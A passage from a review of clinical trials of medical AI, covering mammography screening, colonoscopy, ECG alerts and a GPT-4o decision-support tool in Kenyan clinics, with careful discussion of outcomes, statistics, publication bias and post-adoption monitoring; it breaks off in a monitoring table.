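| Care management | 18 | 17 | Time with blood glucose in the target range |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 | Pain after surgery |
| Clinical decision making | 7 | 6 | Conversations with cancer patients about serious illness |

More than half of the trials therefore measured detection or accuracy. At most 33 of the 86 trials (38%) measured patient outcomes, counting every trial of care management, behaviour and symptoms. The real share is lower, since these groups include measures such as whether patients attended a referral.

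AI did not reliably save time either. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, 18 found a significant decrease, 13 a significant increase and 21 no significant change.

In a newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues included 54 trials from a search that ran to January 2026. They classified 40 (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Their totals for separate types of AI add up to 41 or 42 positive trials, so the positive share can only be given as about three-quarters. They rated the risk of bias as low in 16 trials, of some concern in 26 and high in 12.

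The drop from 81% to 74% doesn't show that results are getting worse, because the two reviews used different inclusion criteria and counted non-inferiority trials differently. Ceccarelli and colleagues included many chatbots and apps for patients. Han and colleagues counted all successful non-inferiority trials as favourable, but Ceccarelli and colleagues were less consistent. They classified a trial as neutral when an AI lifestyle programme proved non-inferior to human coaching for people at risk of diabetes (31.7% and 31.9% reached the goal), but described the finding as a benefit when AI-supported therapy for back pain proved non-inferior to telephone therapy while using about half the therapist time.

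Readers also can't use the newer review to find the share of trials with patient outcomes. Ceccarelli and colleagues list 34 trials with only "clinical" outcomes, but they count diagnostic accuracy as clinical.

The share of trials run at more than one centre varies by field. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review covering almost 1.7 million patients, 58% of the 31 trials were multicentre, compared with only 28.6% in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a review of digital health tools. Cardiology's long tradition of large trials may explain part of the difference.

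### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is among the largest tests of medical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme to standard or AI-supported reading of their mammograms. In standard reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the AI arm, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

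The investigators first published a safety analysis, done when about 80,000 women had taken part, then a comparison of cancer detection in the whole trial, and finally a count of interval cancers. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the first two sets of results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the third.

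| Analysis | Women | Measure, per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Standard | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safety | 80,033 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Detection | About 106,000 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Final | About 106,000 | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

The number of scan readings fell by 44%, and in the interim analysis the false positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. Fewer readings would help a screening programme short of radiologists even if the software found no additional cancers, as long as it didn't cause radiologists to miss more.

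The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met this standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that AI reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but it corresponds to only 11 fewer cancers with about 53,000 women in each arm, and chance could easily produce such a difference.

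The effect on patients of finding more cancers at screening is less clear. Radiologists in the AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by only 0.2. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Some women may benefit from earlier treatment, but others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their cancer would never have harmed them.

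The higher sensitivity in the AI arm (80.5% against 73.8%) doesn't resolve this. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more confident, suggesting that the additional cancers indicate a genuine benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that they were invasive, since many non-invasive growths never become dangerous. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused symptoms is also likely to be small and not to have spread.

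MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography with published results when its final results appeared, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial's results apply best to programmes in which two radiologists read each scan. Where only one radiologist reads each scan, as is usual in the United States, a hospital has no second reading to eliminate.

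### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any growths called adenomas. Detection software watches the video and marks possible growths on the screen. Trials usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In an Italian trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, this rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it, with a reported ratio of 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.45). In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, it was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it.

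Not every trial was positive. In a British trial of 614 patients, described by Ceccarelli and colleagues, the software made no statistically significant difference to the detection of adenomas, the main outcome (P = 0.09). Doctors found polyps, a broader category of growths, in 79.2% of patients with the software and 71.6% without it.

The additional adenomas are mostly small. In the Italian trial, the software increased the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm from 5.8% to 10.6%. Advanced adenomas, the large or abnormal ones most likely to become cancer, matter more for patients. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which the software increased polyp detection but did not significantly increase detection of advanced adenomas.

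Removing a small adenoma could still prevent a cancer many years later. But most small adenomas never become cancer, and each one takes time to remove and examine and may lead to earlier repeat colonoscopies. Of the 32 trials in digestive medicine that measured time, 12 found that procedures took significantly longer with AI and two found that they were shorter. These results don't show whether the software prevents bowel cancer, which neither Repici and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured. Short trials also can't show whether endoscopists lose skill after using the software for a long time.

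### Electrocardiograms

Software can use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to find an irregular heartbeat or to estimate risks that a doctor may not be able to see in the tracing. In a British trial of 1,000 people that Ceccarelli and colleagues include, those who used a handheld ECG device with AI were more likely to receive a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly diagnoses accumulated in the two groups, was 3.9, with a very wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 10.4.

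In EAGLE, a US trial that Yao and colleagues published in 2021, primary care teams worked with or without AI warnings that a patient's heart might be pumping weakly. Among 22,641 patients, doctors newly diagnosed this condition within 90 days in 2.1% of the AI arm and 1.6% of the control arm (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61), a difference of one diagnosis for every 200 patients.

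Lin and colleagues measured deaths in a 2024 trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan. Their software estimated each patient's risk of dying from the ECG and alerted the doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert arm died, compared with 4.3% in the control arm (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the effect is real, the alerts prevented about one death for every 140 patients. However, the upper end of the interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no effect, so the result needs confirmation in other hospitals.

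The two ECG systems helped in different ways. An EAGLE warning could lead to an ultrasound scan of the heart and then a diagnosis, while an alert about a hospital patient in Taiwan could lead to closer monitoring or intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, therefore recommends that investigators state in advance how a system is supposed to help and measure that step directly. This would help hospitals judge whether to expect the same benefit. A hospital with no free intensive care beds, for example, might gain little from an alert that works by moving patients into intensive care.

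Another trial that reported fewer deaths is less convincing. In a US study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, those whose doctors had a decision-support system had 38% lower odds of dying within 30 days. Few modern treatments have an effect that large, and Ceccarelli and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

### Alerts that did not change care

Some accurate systems have had no measurable effect because people didn't act on their output. In a US trial covering 288,832 clinical interactions, Wright and colleagues tested software that looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records. It identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as the comparison method, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of the alerts, and measures of care quality did not improve significantly.

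Even when people pay attention to the software's output, they may already know most of it. Blomberg and colleagues tested a program in Denmark that analyzed 5,242 emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognized 93.7% of cardiac arrests with its alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear improvement to dispatchers disregarding the alerts. But the program detected only 85% of cardiac arrests, so it could have helped only with the few that it detected and dispatchers missed.

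Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful decision-support systems all interrupted clinicians with an alert or gave them an extra risk score, and were not part of the normal steps of the work. This is plausible, but the reviewers looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and Lin and colleagues' system also used alerts.

### Two trials in which both groups improved

In a 2026 trial of a decision-support system for chronic kidney disease, Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned 30 Chinese primary care centres with 3,390 patients (HealthDay, 2026). Kidney specialists trained the doctors in both arms, and centres in the intervention arm also had the system in their electronic records. HealthDay calls the tool a clinical decision support system, a term that covers software with fixed rules as well as machine learning, so the trial is evidence about decision support but not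 necessarily about AI.

Over six months, the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis rose by 21.4 percentage points in the centres with the tool and by 27.9 points in those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cholesterol control and the use of two kinds of protective drugs also improved similarly in both groups, while blood pressure and long-term blood sugar improved in neither.

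The trial suggests that the doctors' training, or something else that changed at the same time, caused the rise of 21 points. A health authority that installed the tool, trained its doctors and compared records before and after would have seen the same rise and could easily have credited the software. The tool may still be useful, since 30 centres may be too few to detect a small benefit and six months is a short time in a disease that usually develops over years.

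Zheng and colleagues suggest that such systems should give feedback and interrupt doctors with alerts. Ceccarelli and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about alerts. Researchers could compare the two approaches by assigning some centres to a version that interrupts doctors and others to one that prepares the right prescription for them to approve.

The second trial, ALLIANCE, tested Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system that uses a language model. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a summary of a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries worked on difficult rheumatology cases. They gave a diagnosis, consulted either the AI system or conventional search tools, and could then revise their answer.

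| | AI system | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The adjusted odds ratio for a correct diagnosis was 0.99 (P = 0.979), so the trial provides no evidence that doctors were more accurate with the AI system than with an ordinary search. As with the kidney tool, the improvement of 11 percentage points would have looked like an effect of the software if the trial had not included a control group.

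Doctors who are equally accurate in less than half the time have gained something, so Yesil Science is too harsh in concluding that the software merely speeds up confident mistakes. But a P value of 0.979 doesn't establish that accuracy was equal. The trial would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude a meaningful loss. The researchers also reported overconfidence and too much reliance on the AI, which could matter more in practice, where a doctor has other reasons to stop looking once an answer appears.

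### How to read a positive trial

A trial's results depend on its main outcome and on which participants the investigators counted. A Spanish trial tested a chatbot to help people stop smoking. Among participants who followed the study plan, 64.7% of the chatbot group and 40.0% of the control group were abstinent after a year. Among all 240 participants, the figures were 27.5% and 15.0%. The lower figures are a better guide for a clinic, since some of its patients will also stop using the chatbot.

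A trial's result also depends on what the AI is compared with. Of the 54 trials in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review, 12 compared the AI with no treatment or a waiting list, 30 with standard care, and 12 with an active alternative delivered by people, such as telephone therapy. An app for back pain or low mood may do better than a waiting list simply because it gives people attention and a daily routine.

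Trials at several sites are more informative because the benefit depends on how well doctors do without the software. In the colonoscopy trials, the adenoma detection rate in the control arm ranged from 8% in one Chinese trial to 40.4% in Italy. AI doubled the rate to 16% in the Chinese trial, an improvement that can't be expected where doctors already find adenomas in 40% of patients. Much of this evidence also comes from a few teams. Han and colleagues found that four groups, three of them companies, conducted 24 of the 37 trials in digestive medicine.

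Finally, a hospital should ask whether it can still buy the version tested in a trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the shares were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%).

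The newer version is probably at least as good, but in a programme that works like MASAI, scans that score 10 get a second reader. If the update changes how many healthy women receive that score, it will change the radiologists' workload. Programmes can check this on their own stored scans before switching, which is much easier than repeating a trial of 100,000 women. Most trial reports don't identify the version well enough for such a check.

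### Trials that nobody published

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish favourable results. Suppose researchers complete 200 trials and half have a favourable result. If 80 of the 100 favourable trials are published but only 20 of the others are, then 80% of published trials will be favourable, even though the AI helped in only half of the 200. The 80% figure is close to the share that Han and colleagues found.

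Nobody knows how close this is to reality. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 review that identified 627 registered trials of AI and could readily find publications for only nine. That figure overstates how many trials go unpublished, because many were still under way and others may have appeared in journals without a link to the register. Some unfavourable trials do get published. Han and colleagues found 16, but half of them reported a significant improvement in a secondary outcome, which may have made them easier to publish.

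*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* did not test statistically for publication bias because such tests need many similar trials and it had too few. A better approach would be to select trials that were due to finish by a certain date, ask the investigators for their results, and compare published trials with unpublished ones. Rokach's list of registered studies would be a good place to start. Until someone does this, the 74% and 81% figures are best understood as the success rates of published trials, not as the chance that a new system will help.

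### Whether process outcomes are enough

Trials that measure patient outcomes can be impractically large. If 0.5% of people developed bowel cancer within ten years of a colonoscopy, and detection software reduced this to 0.45%, a trial with 80% power would need almost 300,000 people in each arm to detect the difference. By the time it ended, hospitals would have replaced the software several times.

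Some process outcomes are firmly linked to health. Harry and colleagues tested a system that prompted US clinicians to offer vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. They measured how many of 5,054 patients completed their vaccination. They did not need to count cancers, because other studies had already shown that the vaccine prevents them. Completion rates were 2.3% with the system and 2.2% without it, so the process outcome was enough to show that the system had failed.

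However, the link between detection and better outcomes has to hold for the additional cases that the software finds. Patients of doctors who find more adenomas later develop fewer bowel cancers, which is why the detection rate is a standard measure of quality. But a doctor with a high rate may also examine the bowel more slowly and thoroughly, and so find more of the dangerous growths. Software that mainly finds additional small adenomas could raise the rate but prevent fewer cancers than expected from the earlier research. In EAGLE the link is stronger, because trials have shown that several drugs help people whose hearts pump weakly. But the patients whom the software identifies may have milder disease than those in the drug trials and so benefit less.

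Process outcomes also leave out much of what patients care about. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, found no trial in which researchers asked patients about their own health or quality of life. A short questionnaire would have added little to the cost of most of these trials and could have revealed harms such as anxiety after a false alarm.

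Investigators can sometimes publish detection rates early, without waiting a decade, and then follow the same people through cancer and death registers, which is relatively cheap in countries such as Sweden. In MASAI, the next screening round could already be informative if radiologists read both groups' scans the same way. If AI had mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group than in the control group in that round. If the number is the same in both groups, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation for the additional cancers found with AI.

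## A language-model tool followed through the stages: AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult is a decision-support system that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced it in February 2024 and built it on GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. Over the next year and a half, researchers studied how often clinicians used the tool, how safe its advice was and whether they made fewer errors with it. Finally, they ran a randomized trial to test whether patients did better. Clinicians' errors fell, but the trial did not show a benefit to patients.

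### How the tool works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a non-doctor with three years of training and a supervised internship. The officer types notes into an electronic record. The second version of AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, without the patient's name, each time the officer finishes a part such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the drugs. Penda's standing instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good and bad care.

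The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer can open the alert or ignore it. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the plan as it is.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a radio report by NPR, describes one such alert. A clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then received a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was possible only because someone had recorded the heart rate in the notes, which are the model's only source of information about the patient.

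### A button that confident clinicians didn't press

In the first version, officers had to click a button and choose the kind of advice they wanted. Obong’o and colleagues found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Some officers used the tool only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch mistakes, because an officer who is confident and wrong won't ask for help. Officers also complained about slow internet and recommendations for drugs they couldn't get in Kenya. The model sometimes misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

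Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's own staff audited 100 random cases soon after the launch. They rated 85 of the model's responses as good and 14 as neutral, and one case had too little information to assess. The auditors judged none of the responses unsafe, though with 99 cases the true share of unsafe responses could still have been as high as about 3%. Officers rated about a third of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up.

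### Harmful and beneficial advice

Outside reviewers were more critical. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had used the first version. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%) and considered 37 of these cases major. At that rate, Penda's audit should have found about eight, but it found none. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

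Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Agweyu and colleagues report that officers adopted only 22% of beneficial advice. The 22% appears to come from 118 cases in which the tool reduced a risk, out of 547 in which the officer's original notes contained one. Among only the cases where the model offered useful guidance (118 heeded and 362 ignored), the share is about 25%, still less than half the rate for harmful advice.

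Reluctance to revise a plan could explain much of why officers were more likely to adopt harmful advice than beneficial advice. When the researchers reviewed the cases marked as major, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer "adopts" such advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting beneficial advice usually requires a change of plan. In 62% of all the visits, officers changed nothing in response to the model. The harm would still be real, because a second opinion that approves a mistake may discourage the officer from looking again.

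The review also had no comparison group, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major cases. It covered only the longest form of advice, which made up 15% of uses in the study by Obong'o and colleagues. Most officers preferred a one-paragraph summary and may have responded to it differently. Follow-up checks found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

### The second version and its active rollout

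Penda designed the second version so that officers no longer had to ask for advice. It first had the tool check the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check earlier. It also fixed a fault that could trap officers in a cycle of red pop-ups.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts those officers would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

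At first, officers who could see the alerts finished 35 to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as officers who couldn't. Penda's staff sat in on visits and found one reason the alerts made little difference was that responses arrived too late, because so many officers were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. From March, managers and experienced colleagues also coached the officers, told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers, and praised those who did well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts, while it stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

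A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows the reduction in errors compared with the group without the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
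| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the active rollout. They may be right, but the tool also became faster in the same weeks, Penda adjusted its instructions, and the officers had more practice. The intervals for the two periods also overlap. The fall in unresolved red alerts is stronger evidence that officers changed what they did. However, their managers were tracking that number, and an officer can sometimes clear an alert by writing more in the notes without treating the patient differently.

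OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, chose the physicians on the panel and employed seven of the 18 authors. Hiding each visit's group from the raters offers some protection against bias. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, which is a bigger worry. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement shouldn't favour either group, but it makes the number of real errors uncertain.

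The study also recorded two deaths that staff had reported as safety concerns, one in each group. The model had produced red alerts in both cases, so it may have given accurate advice that the clinicians never saw. One patient's officer was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen.

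### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the second version. The trial began enrolling patients four days after the rollout ended. The researchers randomized clinical officers instead of patients to limit contamination between the groups, assigning 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, these officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients, of whom 9,347 were in the main analysis.

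The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Interviewers phoned on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two physicians independently judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. In a sample of 2,000 visits, notes from visits with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, completeness and treatment plan. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with the tool.

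### How 2.2% against 2.0% became a 23% reduction

WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, which were slightly worse with the tool. Both results come from the same paper. The 23% is based on an odds ratio of 0.77, which Agweyu and colleagues calculated after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers.

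The adjustment matters because chance spread the two groups unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where more patients were in the AI group, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. This invented example has two clinics, and the tool reduces failures by a fifth in each:

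| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Something similar probably happened in Kenya, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. It is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. On these figures, a modest benefit is more likely than harm, but the trial did not establish one. The AI group had eight more patients with a failure, so "a 23% decrease" is misleading to listeners who will assume it had fewer.

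### What the trial was too small to show

The investigators had planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They later attributed the imprecise result partly to a lower failure rate than they expected, but the control group had the 2% rate they had assumed. A more convincing explanation is that they planned for too large an effect. The tool had reduced treatment errors by 13%, so halving treatment failures would have been remarkable.

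Reliably detecting a true reduction of 23% would take roughly 38,000 patients, based on the usual sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for similarities among an officer's patients. With as many patients per officer as in this trial, that means about 400 officers. Penda has little more than 100, so other clinic networks would have had to join.

Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, gave WEMU a much larger number, about 139,000 people. That figure fits hospital admissions and deaths better than treatment failures. The paper puts the sample needed to study such rare events at more than 100,000 patients, and the same formula gives about 143,000 for detecting a 23% reduction, even before allowing for similarities among patients.

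Because these events were rare, the trial's finding of no evidence of harm is also only weakly reassuring. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The data are therefore compatible with both a large reduction in the odds of a serious event and a near doubling.

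Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. Even if they were right every time, the true rate of serious harm caused by it could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600 patients. Over Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that would be about 250 people. Nothing suggests that the rate is anywhere near that high, but the trial can't rule it out. Reviewers could also easily miss harm from the model approving a mistake, as in the earlier safety review, because the mistake would look like the officer's own.

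The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion says the similar rates should not be taken as proof of equal safety. The discussion's more cautious reading is more reliable. Here, "no evidence of harm" means that the study would probably have detected a common, serious danger but might have missed a rare one.

### Why fewer errors did not mean healthier patients

Part of the answer is that the raters in the earlier study counted many errors. Their results imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later were not feeling better (4.3% without the tool and 3.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance). Most errors therefore can't have had much effect in the first week. Many primary care patients have an illness that will pass whatever the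 officer prescribes.

The ratings may also partly reflect better notes rather than better care, because raters in both studies judged diagnosis and treatment from what the officer had written. The tool prompts officers to write more, and in the trial they could copy its suggestions into the record, so raters may sometimes have been grading the model's text. Researchers found little change in the particular decisions they examined. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure were no better with the tool.

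In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) relied less on notes. They evaluated a language-model tool at two Nigerian clinics using on-site physicians as well as laboratory tests, which can reveal infections that nobody wrote down.

The Kenyan trial would also have missed some real benefits. The boy with the heart defect might well have recovered from his cold within 14 days, so he could have counted as a success even without the alert. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient may be less satisfied when an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, and then go to another clinic.

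Finally, officers often didn't follow the advice fully. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 20% and partly in 57%. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to ordinary use than to the coached weeks of March and April. A trial that kept the coaching might have found a larger effect, but clinics adopting the tool would then have needed to provide the same coaching to expect that effect.

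### What each study added

| Study | Version | Patients seen | Published | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use and interviews (Obong’o and colleagues) | First | February to October 2024 | February 2026 | Officers skipped the tool when they felt confident |
| Safety review (Agweyu and colleagues) | First | July to September 2024 | March 2026 | Some advice was harmful, and officers ignored most good advice |
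| Rollout (Korom and colleagues) | Second | January to April 2025 | July 2025 | Officers made fewer errors, mainly once the tool was faster and they had coaching |
| Trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | Second | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | Any short-term benefit to patients was probably modest |

Each study found something the previous one could not. Laboratory testing would not have shown that officers avoid pressing a button, and interviews with satisfied officers did not uncover the harmful advice. Without the silent comparison group in the rollout, Penda would have had trouble noticing that its first month of alerts had almost no effect. If research had stopped after the rollout, the published record would have contained only reports of fewer errors and satisfied users.

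However, the stages informed each other less well than the table suggests. Penda advertised for the safety reviewers on 30 January 2025, the day it began rolling out the second version, and relied on its in-house audit of 100 cases for the rollout. The trial then started too soon afterwards for anyone to have analysed the rollout's results properly. With a pause of two or three months, the investigators might have planned for a smaller effect, recruited more officers or kept the coaching.

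The short gap may also have made the tool look less useful in the trial than it was. About half of Penda's officers had just used the tool for up to 11 weeks, and Korom and colleagues found that these officers had begun to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. Some of them may have been in the trial's control group and kept their new habits.

### A result about a model from the year before

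The trial's last patients enrolled in July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues submitted their paper that December, and the journal accepted it on 2 June 2026. It was published on 26 June, 14 months after the first patient enrolled, which isn't slow for a medical trial. About half of the time after enrolment ended went to follow-up, analysis and writing, and the rest to review and publication.

GPT-4o was behind newer models before the trial ended. Korom and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that o3 was OpenAI's most capable model for health. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. By publication, there was a good deal of evidence about GPT-4o in Penda's clinics, but a clinic that wanted to use the tool with a newer model had no trial of that combination.

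Even the tested version is slightly uncertain, because the paper identifies it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o but enrolment began in April. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise. The uncertainty remains although the trial followed CONSORT-AI, the guideline's lead author co-wrote the paper, and the researchers published their full instructions to the model, which most trials of language models don't do.

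Some of the findings should still hold if a newer model replaces GPT-4o. Colds will still be mild, and officers who are busy or confident may still ignore alerts. The share of unsafe advice is much more likely to change. Penda can easily replace the model inside AI Consult. To see whether the advice had improved, it could run a new model silently for a few weeks and have physicians compare the two sets of alerts. Mateen told WEMU that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

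## After adoption: software updates, monitoring and effects on users

A system can stay in use for years after its trial ends, and its patients, users and software may all change in that time. Hospitals monitor it to catch dataset shift, new habits among users, the effects of updates, and errors too rare for a trial to reveal.

A harmful error that occurs once in 10,000 uses will probably not appear in a trial with 5,000 patients in the AI arm. A hospital group that uses the system 200,000 times a year can expect about 20 such errors, but staff have to recognize and report them. Dataset shift may begin when a hospital buys a different scanner or opens a ward for sicker patients.

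Users' habits can change long after they have learned to operate the software. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that clinicians and members of the public change how they question a language model as they gain experience with it. A doctor who at first asked only about drug doses might later paste in a patient's whole record and ask for a treatment plan, which may be a use nobody tested.

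Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that developers track model drift and software stability, while hospitals monitor how staff use the software and whether care remains safe. They consider complaints and reports of serious events insufficient. One reason is that a doctor can complain about a false alert but may never learn of an alert that should have appeared. Under this division of work, the developer usually can't see what happened to patients, and the hospital can't see what changed in the model. A contract requiring each to share this information with the other would help.

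### A monitoring plan

A hospital needs a baseline, and the trial usually provides the best one. The hospital should use the same definition of a performance error as the trial, because Liu and colleagues let investigators choose their own. Those definitions can range from a small drop in accuracy to a failure to produce any output. If the hospital used a different definition, its error rate could look better or worse than the trial's even if nothing had changed.

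The table shows a possible plan for an alert tool. The limits are only examples, and a hospital should set its own based on how much harm an error could cause.

| What the hospital records | How often it checks | Result that calls for action | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
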